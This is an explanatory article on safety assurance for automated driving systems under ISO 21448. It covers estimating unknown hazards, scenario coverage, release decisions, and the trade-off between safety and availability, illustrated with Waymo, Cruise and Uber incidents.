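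| | System with 10 causes | System with 10,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes found and fixed** | 10 | About 100 |
| **Share of all causes** | 100% | 1% |
| **Unnecessary braking after the fixes** | Practically none | Once every 1,010 hours |
| **Driving needed to get down to once every 10,000 hours** | 23,000 hours | 23 million hours |

The company with 10,000 causes of unnecessary braking made ten times as many fixes as the other company, but its cars still brake unnecessarily almost as often as before. Each of its fixes removed one ten-thousandth of the problem, while each of the other company's fixes removed a tenth.

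In a talk at a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) made the same comparison in miles. After a billion miles of testing, a company whose system has 100 causes of surprises has seen each about ten times. If the system has 100,000 causes, the company has seen 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Engineers speak of a heavy tail when many causes are individually rare but matter in total. Koopman put a question mark after the term on his slide, and nobody has yet counted the causes directly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the conditions within an ODD as long-tailed and potentially heavy-tailed. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues found that a power law,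 a typical heavy-tailed distribution, fits the rare behaviour of both human-driven and automated vehicles. This makes a heavy tail of hazards plausible, but unusual driving by other vehicles is only one source of triggering conditions.

Unknown hazards can also come from combinations of familiar things. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay until the worker turns the sign. Any training data will contain people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination.

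### A discovery curve that flattens

Real systems probably have both common and rare causes. Suppose the invented highway system brakes unnecessarily under 10 common conditions, each met once in 10,000 hours, and 1,200 rare ones, each met once in 10 million hours. The limit is still 10⁻⁴ unnecessary brakings per hour. In 100,000 hours, the fleet records 112 unnecessary brakings. The common conditions cause 100 of these, ten each, and 12 of the rare conditions cause one each.

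The simplest stopping rule is to plot the number of different causes found against the hours driven and stop when the curve flattens. Here, the fleet finds about 11 causes in the first 20,000 hours and only 2 or 3 in the last 20,000, so the curve looks almost flat. However, each new cause appears as an unnecessary braking, and the expected 2.4 new causes in the last 20,000 hours amount to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ unnecessary brakings per hour. The causes still to be found are therefore enough to exceed the limit.

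Whatever the curve's shape, developers therefore need to compare its slope with the limit. They also need to know why a curve has flattened. A fleet that keeps driving the same routes will run out of new causes to find there, and staff who get used to the work may start recording new kinds of events under existing categories.

### Coverage of a scenario catalogue

Developers can instead list the kinds of scenario the system may meet and stop when the tests have covered the list. ISO 21448 encourages this. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the test strategy must consider "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", and that the tests as a whole must represent the possible scenarios.

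Measured coverage depends on which types of scenario the catalogue lists. If the tests include 490 of 500 listed types, coverage is 98%. If the team then discovers 500 types it had overlooked, coverage falls to 49%, although neither the car nor the tests have changed. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario, so testers need a rule for when to stop.

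The proposed rule requires knowing in advance how the scenario types are distributed. If the developers know that there are ten types and that each occurs once in 10,000 hours, about 53,000 hours of driving give a 95% chance of seeing them all. But if an eleventh type occurs once in 100,000 hours, those 53,000 hours give only a 41% chance of seeing it. The amount of driving required depends mostly on the rarest type, which the developers know least about.

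Research reviews confirm that completeness is the weak point. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and listed coverage among the open issues. They knew of no method that completely defines an ODD.

Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, examined 159 articles on generating test scenarios. They sorted the methods into five groups:

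- Data-driven methods derive scenarios from recorded traffic.
- Optimisation searches for the scenarios that are hardest for the system, for example those that leave the car the least room to drive.
- Combinational methods split scenarios into building blocks and combine them systematically.
- Expert-based methods use human knowledge, such as traffic rules.
- Random methods, which are rare in the literature, choose the values by chance.

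Birkemeyer and colleagues checked the completeness of methods that claimed or had the potential to cover every aspect of a scenario, from the road surface to the weather, and found elements missing from each. No automated method covered everything that a real ODD probably contains, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. Experts can add such things by hand, but not on the scale that testing needs.

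Reviewers can show that a set of scenarios is incomplete by finding one missing element, but they cannot check every possible element to show that it is complete. A method can cover a delimited operational design domain (ODD), but completeness then depends on how the ODD is delimited. A nearly complete list of elements may be possible for a shuttle route through a closed car park, whereas a list for "highways in good weather" would have to include every object that could fall off a truck.

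Optimisation finds dangerous scenarios but concentrates on a few regions, while combinational methods cover a wider range of scenarios but are not designed to find dangerous ones. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommend combining them and suggest mutation testing, in which engineers build known faults into a system and count how many the scenarios expose. This would measure how well the scenarios reveal faults, but only faults that the engineers could think of.

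More recent work has not closed the gap. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a new framework for choosing test cases. Its developers leave the creation of rare or unseen scenarios to future research.

### Estimating what the tests missed

The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next event will be of an unseen kind, without needing a list of possible causes. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives this estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events observed.

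To see why, take one of the 112 unnecessary brakings out of the log at random. If its cause appears nowhere else in the log, the remaining 111 events gave no warning of it. This is true of 12 of the 112. The next braking on the road is in almost the same position relative to the log, so the chance that it has a new cause is about 12 in 112, or 11%. Multiplying this by the rate of unnecessary braking gives the rate of braking from new causes:

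(12 / 112) × (112 / 100,000 hours) = 12 / 100,000 hours = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁴ even if every fix for the known causes works perfectly, so the developers have to keep searching or change the system.

The estimate has no confidence bound. A different 100,000 hours might have produced 8 one-off causes or 17. As a rough guide, developers can treat the 12 as a Poisson count, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 19 one-off causes, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, they could observe at most 4 one-off causes in 100,000 hours. With none, the estimate would be zero, but the upper limit would be 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for a test with no events. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four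 times as many events.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that road testing easily violates:

- Conditions stay the same. If the fleet drove only in summer, the estimate covers unseen summer causes and leaves out those of winter.
- The system stays the same. A team that repairs each cause immediately never sees one twice. All 22 causes in the example would then count as one-offs, and the estimate would nearly double to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The team could keep the old software running in the background and count its errors, but the result would not include new problems that the repairs introduced.
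- Events are independent. Koopman warns that a power outage can confront many robotaxis with the same unusual situation at once. If 20 test cars brake for one new cause on the same evening, it no longer counts as a one-off, although the fleet has met it on only one occasion.
- Engineers can tell the kinds apart. If they file all 12 one-offs under "unusual reflections", that becomes one kind seen 12 times, and the estimate drops to zero.

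The last assumption is especially doubtful for neural networks. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that a rare case can be a driving situation or a small change in a patch of an image. Engineers may have no name for the pattern that misled the network, in which case they cannot tell whether two failures had the same cause.

Severity also matters. Twelve one-off causes of gentle braking are less serious than one failure to see a pedestrian, so developers should make a separate estimate for each kind of hazardous behaviour.

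### Applying such estimates to traffic data

Researchers have begun to apply methods of this type to driving. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues ask how to tell whether there are enough field data and how far the data are from complete. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) has developed StreetWise, a method that collects scenarios from real traffic and is meant to provide statistics on how often they occur and how complete the collection is.

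Celin (2019), in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, a thesis written with TNO, compared two ways of measuring how complete a scenario database is. One uses expert knowledge to work out how many classes of scenario are possible and compares that number with the number in the database. The other applies estimators that biologists use to infer how many species live in an area from those they have caught. Celin first tried them on part of a highway database for which the true number of classes was known, and then on all of it.

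Many classes can remain unseen even when their combined probability is small. In the highway example, the team has found only 22 of 1,210 causes, or less than 2%, but the rest account for only 11% of the unnecessary braking. The 11% matters more for a release decision because it indicates how often cars will meet something new. A new scenario in traffic data may also be harmless, since a system can handle many situations it has never met. A catalogue's completeness therefore shows what the tests might have missed, but not how often the system will fail.

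The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the scenarios. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2026) sorts highway scenarios with a neural network that can produce catalogues of different sizes. More categories describe traffic more precisely but need more data before the catalogue is complete, so a company can make its data look more complete by using broader categories. Reviewers should ask for the result at several levels of detail.

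*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to cover conditions that appear too rarely in the data, as well as those that never appear. This suits machine learning, since a network that has seen one overturned truck may not recognise another. The paper deals with sensing devices, not cars, and notes that researchers have seldom linked such estimates to the risk of deploying a system.

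For now, these estimates provide better grounds for continuing a search than for ending it. Many causes seen only once are strong evidence that others remain undiscovered. A small number of such causes may mean that few remain, but it may also mean that the fleet drove on easy roads or that the categories were too broad.

### Positive trust balance

Developers may run out of money or time before they can show with high confidence that the risk from unknown hazards is small. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) expect this to happen usually, because only large-scale driving after release could provide the missing evidence.

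They illustrate the problem with a company that simulates 10 billion miles, bases the simulations on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checks them with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 50 kinds of such event, about 18 will be missing, and the cars will meet one of those 18 every 5.4 million miles. If one encounter in ten is fatal, these missing events alone will cause a death every 54 million miles. The company's claim of at most one death per 100 million miles would be false, even if the road tests had passed without an incident.

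Koopman and Wagner propose that developers may release a system if the evidence supports an expectation that it is safe enough, although the uncertainty is still large. They call this a positive trust balance. In return for lower confidence at release, developers must meet four conditions:

- They carry out analysis, simulation and testing to the greatest extent that is reasonably practicable.
- They apply established safety standards to conventional software and avoid known bad practices, such as training a network on the data reserved for validation.
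- After release, they track safety performance indicators, which are measures tied to the claims in the safety case, and respond to all incidents, including near misses.
- They maintain a strong safety culture. In particular, they do not set low initial goals on the grounds that later updates will fix the problems.

The highway system with 10,000 rare causes shows why this is attractive. Reaching the limit takes 23 million hours of driving. Fifty test cars driving 12 hours a day would need 105 years, while 100,000 customers' cars, each using the system for 100 hours a year, would need 2.3 years. But the customers' cars would find about 9,000 of the causes, each through one unnecessary braking. If 1 in 10,000 of those brakings is fatal, as the developers of the invented system assumed, the expected number of deaths is 0.9. A system that met the limit from the start would cause about 0.2 in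 the same time. Learning on public roads would therefore cause an expected 0.7 additional deaths, provided that every car reports every event and engineers fix each cause immediately.

Critics could object, as with other transfers of risk, that the people who bear the risk did not agree to it. Koopman and Wagner point to the lives that early deployment might save, but also acknowledge that the cars might turn out to be worse than human drivers. The developers do not know which is the case.

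The word "practicable" is also a problem because it again lets the amount of effort determine when testing ends. Koopman and Wagner discuss testing "to the limits of economic practicality", and a poor company reaches those limits sooner than a rich one. A regulator could prevent this by ignoring the company's finances when judging what is practicable, as HSE does under ALARP.

The other conditions are hard to check before release. An outside reviewer can count test hours but cannot easily measure a safety culture, and a company may break its promise to respond to every incident if it has a bad financial year. Monitoring also misses some failures, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist does not record a near miss. Deaths are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. If the true rate were 8 deaths per 100 million hours instead of an expected 2, the customers' fleet would have 0.8 deaths on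 average in its first year instead of 0.2, and the most likely number would be zero either way.

These objections are weakest for a small pilot service, which Koopman and Wagner also discuss, because fewer people are exposed and the company can examine every event. The objections are strongest when a manufacturer activates a function in 100,000 cars at once. Koopman and Wagner would require an expectation of acceptable safety in both cases, but a regulator could also tie fleet size to the confidence reached so far.

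### Risk and uncertainty about risk

In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) distinguish residual risk from assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the safety argument holds. This doubt can arise because developers have not specified safe behaviour for every situation, the system reacts unpredictably to new events, or the statistical evidence is weak.

Under ISO 21448, developers have to argue that the remaining unknown triggering conditions are rare, and Burton and McDermid consider that argument very uncertain. The uncertainty grows with the complexity of the system and its task. For example, a system that warns drivers about speed limits is easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians in a city.

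*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) dissents, noting that assurance uncertainty can be rephrased as a residual risk because the general risk standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This is reasonable for a single decision about release. Suppose the developers estimate a 90% chance that their system causes 1 death per 100 million hours and a 10% chance that it causes 20. The average is 2.9, just under the limit of 3, and the expected number of deaths is the same as for a well-understood system with a rate of 2.9.

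More evidence would be of little use for the well-understood system, which the developers can improve only by changing it or restricting its use. Evidence is valuable for the uncertain system because it would show whether they have a very good product or one they must withdraw. The uncertain system also needs closer monitoring after release.

Burton and McDermid therefore argue for assurance that continues throughout a system's life. Developers check the assumptions in the safety case against what happens on the road, looking for new triggering conditions or changes in how often known ones occur. They decide in advance which observations will lead to a review. If they find a flaw in the argument, they can gather more evidence, modify the system or restrict the ODD. Uncertainty can grow even if nobody changes the car, for instance when a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads.

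The search before release can stop, but developers have to keep looking for new hazards for as long as the vehicles drive. The standards partly support this. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release, and they may have to reconsider the risk if a new hazard emerges. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that UL 4600 requires performance indicators and feedback from the field, partly because unforeseen rare events will continue after deployment.

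Burton and McDermid also want systems to be resilient, meaning able to cope with conditions nobody foresaw. Robotaxi companies try to achieve this with remote assistants, people who advise the car when it requests help. Koopman considers them essential but points out that the car has to detect that it needs help. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, where the car should request help.

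### What more effort can buy

Additional work can reduce the uncertainty, the risk, both or neither. In the highway example, the developers have several options:

| Further work | Risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **100,000 more hours on representative roads, with few new causes found** | Almost unchanged | Falls |
| **Excluding a type of road where the system often fails** | Falls | May fall, if the remaining roads are better known |
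| **Retraining the network to fix one rare cause** | Falls slightly, or rises if the change does damage elsewhere | Rises until new tests are complete |
| **100,000 more hours on routes the fleet already knows well** | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Koopman reports that retraining does not always correct a behaviour, even when it is known to be hazardous. He suspects that this is related to end-to-end learning, in which one network handles the whole task from sensor data to driving, so engineers cannot easily work out which data would change a particular behaviour.

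If the tail is heavy, looking for individual causes achieves little for the effort. Another 10,000 hours of driving would reveal about one new cause, and fixing it would prevent one unnecessary braking per 10 million hours. A measure that limits the harm from any cause, including those still unknown, can do much more. If the developers make the car brake less hard when its sensors disagree, and this halves the chance that the vehicle behind runs into it, the permitted rate of unnecessary braking doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is just above the rough upper limit of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for unseen causes. The developers could then stop searching, provided that the fixes for the known causes work, the 100,000 hours represent customers' driving and the gentler braking does not cause more collisions in real emergencies.

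## What does greater safety cost in availability?

Developers who cannot find or fix a hazard can still restrict the system to avoid it, for example by forbidding driving in rain, capping the speed, or making the car stop whenever its sensors disagree. Betschinske and colleagues list such functional restrictions among the ways ISO 21448 lets developers deal with a risk. Each restriction reduces the system's availability, so people can use it less often or on fewer roads.

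Lost availability is inconvenient, and it also affects safety, because people whose automated car is unavailable usually travel some other way, which carries its own risk.

### What a restriction takes away

| Measure | Hazard it reduces | Service it costs | Risk it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Excluding heavy rain** | Sensors miss obstacles | No automated trips in heavy rain | People drive themselves in the rain |
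| **Lower top speed** | Long stopping distance | Often usable only in traffic jams | Faster traffic runs into a slow car |
| **Braking on weaker evidence** | Missed obstacles | Rougher rides | Rear-end collisions, passengers falling |
| **Earlier handover to a person** | Late or hurried takeovers | Less time in which the person can do something else | More handovers to someone who was not watching |
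| **Stopping when in doubt** | Driving on with poor information | Interrupted trips | A stationary car in moving traffic |

Safety measures reduce availability most at Level 3 and above. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping aid whose engineers simply limit how hard it can steer. The driver can then correct most of its errors, so one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours may be acceptable. A Level 3 system cannot rely on a driver who is watching the road, so its developers restrict where and how fast it drives.

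The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping at first limited Level 3 systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but the approved products are slower. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. In December 2024, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of the autobahn.

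Stopping distance explains much of the caution. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h, 71 metres from 95 km/h and 127 metres from 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, its sensors must recognise a lost tyre or a stopped car about four times as far away as at 60 km/h.

Suppose an owner drives 300 hours a year, 12 of them in motorway jams below 60 km/h. A system limited to such jams is available for at most 4% of their driving. Few people may want to pay for that. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs.

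### Where to set the threshold for braking

A car's software cannot detect obstacles with certainty, so it brakes when the evidence passes a threshold. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and conclude that no current system can meet it with certainty, because intensive testing always turns up exceptions. Developers can reduce missed detections by lowering the threshold, but the car then also brakes more often for shadows and radar echoes. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO names two hazards from such false braking, rear-end collisions and occupants falling.

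To compare missed obstacles with unnecessary braking, suppose the invented highway system's fleet meets 10,000 real obstacles in 100 million hours, and 1 in 10 of the obstacles it misses leads to a death. As before, 1 in 10,000 cases of unnecessary braking leads to a death.

| Threshold | Obstacles missed | Unnecessary brakings | Deaths from misses | Deaths from unnecessary braking | Total deaths |
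|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Low** | 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.05 |

One missed obstacle does as much harm here as 1,000 unnecessary brakings. Lowering the threshold from high to middle causes 500 extra brakings for each miss it prevents, so it reduces total harm. Lowering it again, from middle to low, causes 10,000 for each, so it increases total harm. The low threshold, the most sensitive setting, is the most dangerous of the three, and it also causes more unnecessary brakings than the developers' limit of one every 10,000 hours.

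The best braking threshold depends on the traffic and the passengers. With no vehicle behind, unnecessary braking rarely hurts a seated passenger, so the car can brake on weak evidence. In a shuttle bus, the same braking could throw several standing passengers to the floor, even on an empty road.

False braking is a problem on the road. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that the cars braked unexpectedly at highway speed while driver assistance was on. That is roughly one complaint for every 1,200 cars. The agency knew of no related crashes at the time. These figures are not enough to calculate a rate per kilometre, because most owners do not complain to a regulator and nobody counted how far the cars had driven.

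Suppressing false braking can also cause deaths. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. To prevent unnecessary emergency braking, Uber had programmed a one-second delay between recognising an emergency and acting on it. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds to act. Uber relied on the test driver to step in, but she was not watching the road.

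Better sensors, or more of them, can reduce both errors at once. In the pedestrian example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes when two of its three sensor channels call for it. They call this rule "often a suitable compromise" because a single wrong channel can neither cause a false braking nor prevent a necessary one. Suppose each channel misses an obstacle in 1 case out of 1,000, reports a false one equally often, and errs independently of the others:

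| Rule for braking | Chance of missing an obstacle | Chance of a false braking |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one of three channels** | 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| **Two of three** | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| **All three** | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The real figures will be worse, because channels can fail together. But three channels still give developers more room to balance safety and availability than any adjustment of one channel's threshold.

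### When stopping adds risk

A car that cannot continue its trip brings itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Level 3 systems do this if the person does not take over. Under the UN regulation, the car first asks the person to take over and normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins a gradual stop. In the simplest designs, it stops in its own lane, even on a motorway.

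The risk in a minimal risk condition is minimal only compared with the alternatives. Suppose a car loses a sensor 5 kilometres before an exit. If it stops in its lane, it waits 15 minutes for help, and cars stopped there are hit on average once every 500 hours, so the chance of a crash is 1 in 2,000. If it drives on to the exit, and the missing sensor raises its crash rate a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 50 per million kilometres, the chance is 1 in 4,000. Driving on is therefore safer in this example.

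Moving a stopped vehicle to a better place can also do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres because its system had not recognised that she was underneath.

Stops also add up across a fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If 1 ride in 1,000 ended with a car standing in a lane for 10 minutes, the fleet would block lanes for about 83 hours a week. Many cars can also stop together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars can cross junctions with dark signals, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. So many cars asked at once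 that the staff fell behind and cars stood waiting at junctions.

Firefighters and ambulance crews have complained most. San Francisco's first responders describe blocked routes and slower responses in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). NHTSA found a "pattern of driverless AVs" interfering with emergency work (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). The agency said that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and it demanded solutions by the end of July 2026 (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). Crash statistics do not include patients whose ambulances are delayed behind a robotaxi, so a developer whose acceptance criterion counts only crashes would miss this harm.

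States have started to regulate how robotaxis affect emergency response. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Moon (2026) writes in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. California's emergency officials can also send an electronic request that obliges a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car that can only stop when something unusual happens cannot comply with such a request.

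Developers design degraded modes so that a car with a fault can keep driving under tighter limits. It might slow down, stay in the right-hand lane and leave at the next exit. To do this, it needs backup systems for braking, steering and powering its computers, and enough sensors to detect its surroundings if one fails.

Losing a sensor brings back the threshold problem. With two of the three channels left, the car can brake when either one signals for it, which raises the chance of false braking to about 2 in 1,000, or only when both do, which raises the chance of a miss to 2 in 1,000. Slowing down makes the first option more acceptable because the car then brakes from a lower speed, but driving slowly on a fast road is also dangerous. A degraded mode is suitable for reaching the nearest safe place. A developer who let the car finish a two-hour journey in this mode would be using availability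 to justify a risk that the original design was meant to avoid.

### Who drives the kilometres that the system gives up?

Whether a narrower operational design domain (ODD) makes the roads safer depends on what happens to the trips it excludes. Suppose a system could drive 100 million kilometres a year, and human drivers have 2 crashes per million kilometres on all of those roads. The system has 3 crashes per million kilometres on 5% of the distance, perhaps where roadworks are common, 0.5 on another 20%, and 0.4 on the remaining 75%.

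| Crashes a year | System drives everything | People take back 5% | People take back 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the worst 5%** | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| **On the next 20%** | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| **On the remaining 75%** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **All crashes** | 55 | 50 | 80 |
| **Crashes with the system driving** | 55 | 40 | 30 |
| **System's crashes per million km** | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Handing back the worst 5% prevents 5 crashes, but handing back the next 20% adds 30, so more people are in crashes overall even though the system's residual risk has fallen. Because the last two rows improve at each step, a developer who reports only the system's own record would appear to have made progress both times.

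Rates of this size are realistic. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an American insurance institute's study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles (about 0.8 per million kilometres), compared with 4.06 (about 2.5) for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

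A developer might still give up the good 20% because the system cannot distinguish it from the bad 5%. If a car does not recognise roadworks, its developers cannot program it to avoid them, so they have to exclude every road where roadworks might appear.

This calculation assumes that people then drive themselves. That is nearly always true for a Level 3 car, since the owner is already in the driver's seat, but robotaxi passengers have more choice. If all of them took a train with 0.1 crashes per million kilometres, handing back the 20% would prevent 8 crashes instead of adding 30. If some took the train and the rest drove, the restriction would add crashes once more than about a fifth of them drove. Others may not travel at all, which also prevents crashes but could mean that someone who cannot drive misses a hospital appointment.

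Handing the worst 5% of kilometres back to the driver is right under either assumption, unless the handovers cause harm. If those 5 million kilometres consist of separate one-kilometre stretches, a Level 3 system has to hand over 5 million times, and one crash per million handovers would cancel the whole saving. Restrictions work best when they remove large connected blocks of driving, such as a whole road or season, and worst when they require frequent handovers.

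### The freeway restriction of November 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, and by June it had recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had driven into freeway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). It began bringing the rides back in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

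Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Sataua reports that three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways.

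The California DMV called Waymo's operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing cars that repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present, despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo can return once it provides sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

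Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five of the operating areas, out of 13, where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said that nobody had been hurt, that no collision had occurred, and that it was working with state officials to resume the rides (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and still offers rides on city streets.

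By the end of the month Waymo had also filed a recall of 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The remedy for now is to stop the cars from using freeways. Closed lanes make up a small part of any freeway, but because the cars could not reliably recognise them, Waymo had to give up the open lanes too.

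The restriction may not reduce the total number of crashes, because some passengers will take a human-driven car on the same freeway. Others will ride in a Waymo on city streets, where there are more junctions and pedestrians. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

But the DMV had a good reason to act without one. Road workers behind a barrier have not chosen to share their lane with a robotaxi, and a lower average crash rate elsewhere does not protect them. ISO's two-part condition leads to the same decision. Waymo and the DMV both knew of the scenario, it endangered a particular group, and it had happened again after a correction. The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety, because 11 incidents are too few to show how often such an entry would kill someone.

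The pause also slows the collection of the evidence needed to end it. Eleven incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9 are about 0.28 a day. To show with 95% confidence that a correction had cut the rate to a tenth, Waymo would need about 109 days without an incident at the same amount of freeway driving. If its supervised test cars cover a tenth of that distance, this would take about three years. The requirement could be higher, since three of the incidents fell on one day and were probably not independent. It could also be much lower if the test cars seek out construction zones, which cars in ordinary service encounter only by chance. Targeted testing makes sense for this hazard because engineers know which condition they are looking for.

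### The cost of waiting

An automated driving system has no availability until its developers release it. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves examined how delaying release would affect road deaths in the United States. They compared allowing companies to sell automated cars once these are 10% safer than the average human driver with making them wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of the short-term futures they modelled and in every long-term one. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

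To see where the result comes from, suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on certain roads. A system that takes over all the driving starts out 10% safer and improves by 8 percentage points a year until it is 90% safer. Over 15 years, it prevents 910 deaths. If a company instead waits until the system is 90% safer, and testing alone improves it just as fast, the company releases it after 10 years and prevents 450 deaths in the same 15 years. If testing alone takes 15 years to reach 90%, the system prevents none in that time.

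This depends more on the later improvement than on the first 10%. Suppose the developers were wrong and the system starts out 20% more dangerous than human drivers. If it improves at the same pace, it causes 36 additional deaths in the first three years, makes up for them by the sixth, and has prevented a net 538 deaths by the fifteenth. If it does not improve, it causes 20 additional deaths every year.

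There are several good objections:

- Nobody could verify a 10% advantage before release. At the US death rate, about 25 billion miles of driving would give only an even chance of showing it with 95% confidence.
- The people who die in the first years are not the ones whom the system saves later, and many of them never agreed to the exchange.
- Improvement is not automatic. Waymo's closed-lane incidents continued after its first correction, although the company had a large fleet from which to learn.
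- An early crash can cost more than its victims. If a government bans the system for five years, the later benefit shrinks. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies wanting to expand need cars that are "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

The argument against waiting for near perfection is still sound, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. It is weak as a defence of any particular release, because it treats the choice as one between releasing everywhere and waiting. Developers can also release the system only on roads where they have shown that it performs well. In the example with 100 million kilometres, a release on all but the worst 5% of them loses none of the safety benefit that the argument is about.

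### How much availability can a standard protect?

ISO's 2019 specification set no minimum level of availability, and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues gives no figure for its "reasonable level" either. Leaving the level open is probably right for an optional function, since a regulator has no reason to insist that a car company offer automated driving in snow.

Emergency braking is different because it protects people only while it is switched on. If developers disable it above 80 km/h to avoid false alarms, drivers lose that protection at higher speeds. A standard can reasonably require such functions to work across a minimum range of speeds and conditions.

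A standard for automated driving systems (ADS) could instead require developers to state, for each restriction, how many kilometres it removes, how people are likely to make those trips, and how many crashes that adds or prevents. Developers would also report how often the cars stop in traffic and for how long. This would expose a restriction that improves the system's record by leaving worse drivers to cover 20 million kilometres that the system would have driven safely. It would also give some weight to passengers who have no other way to travel.

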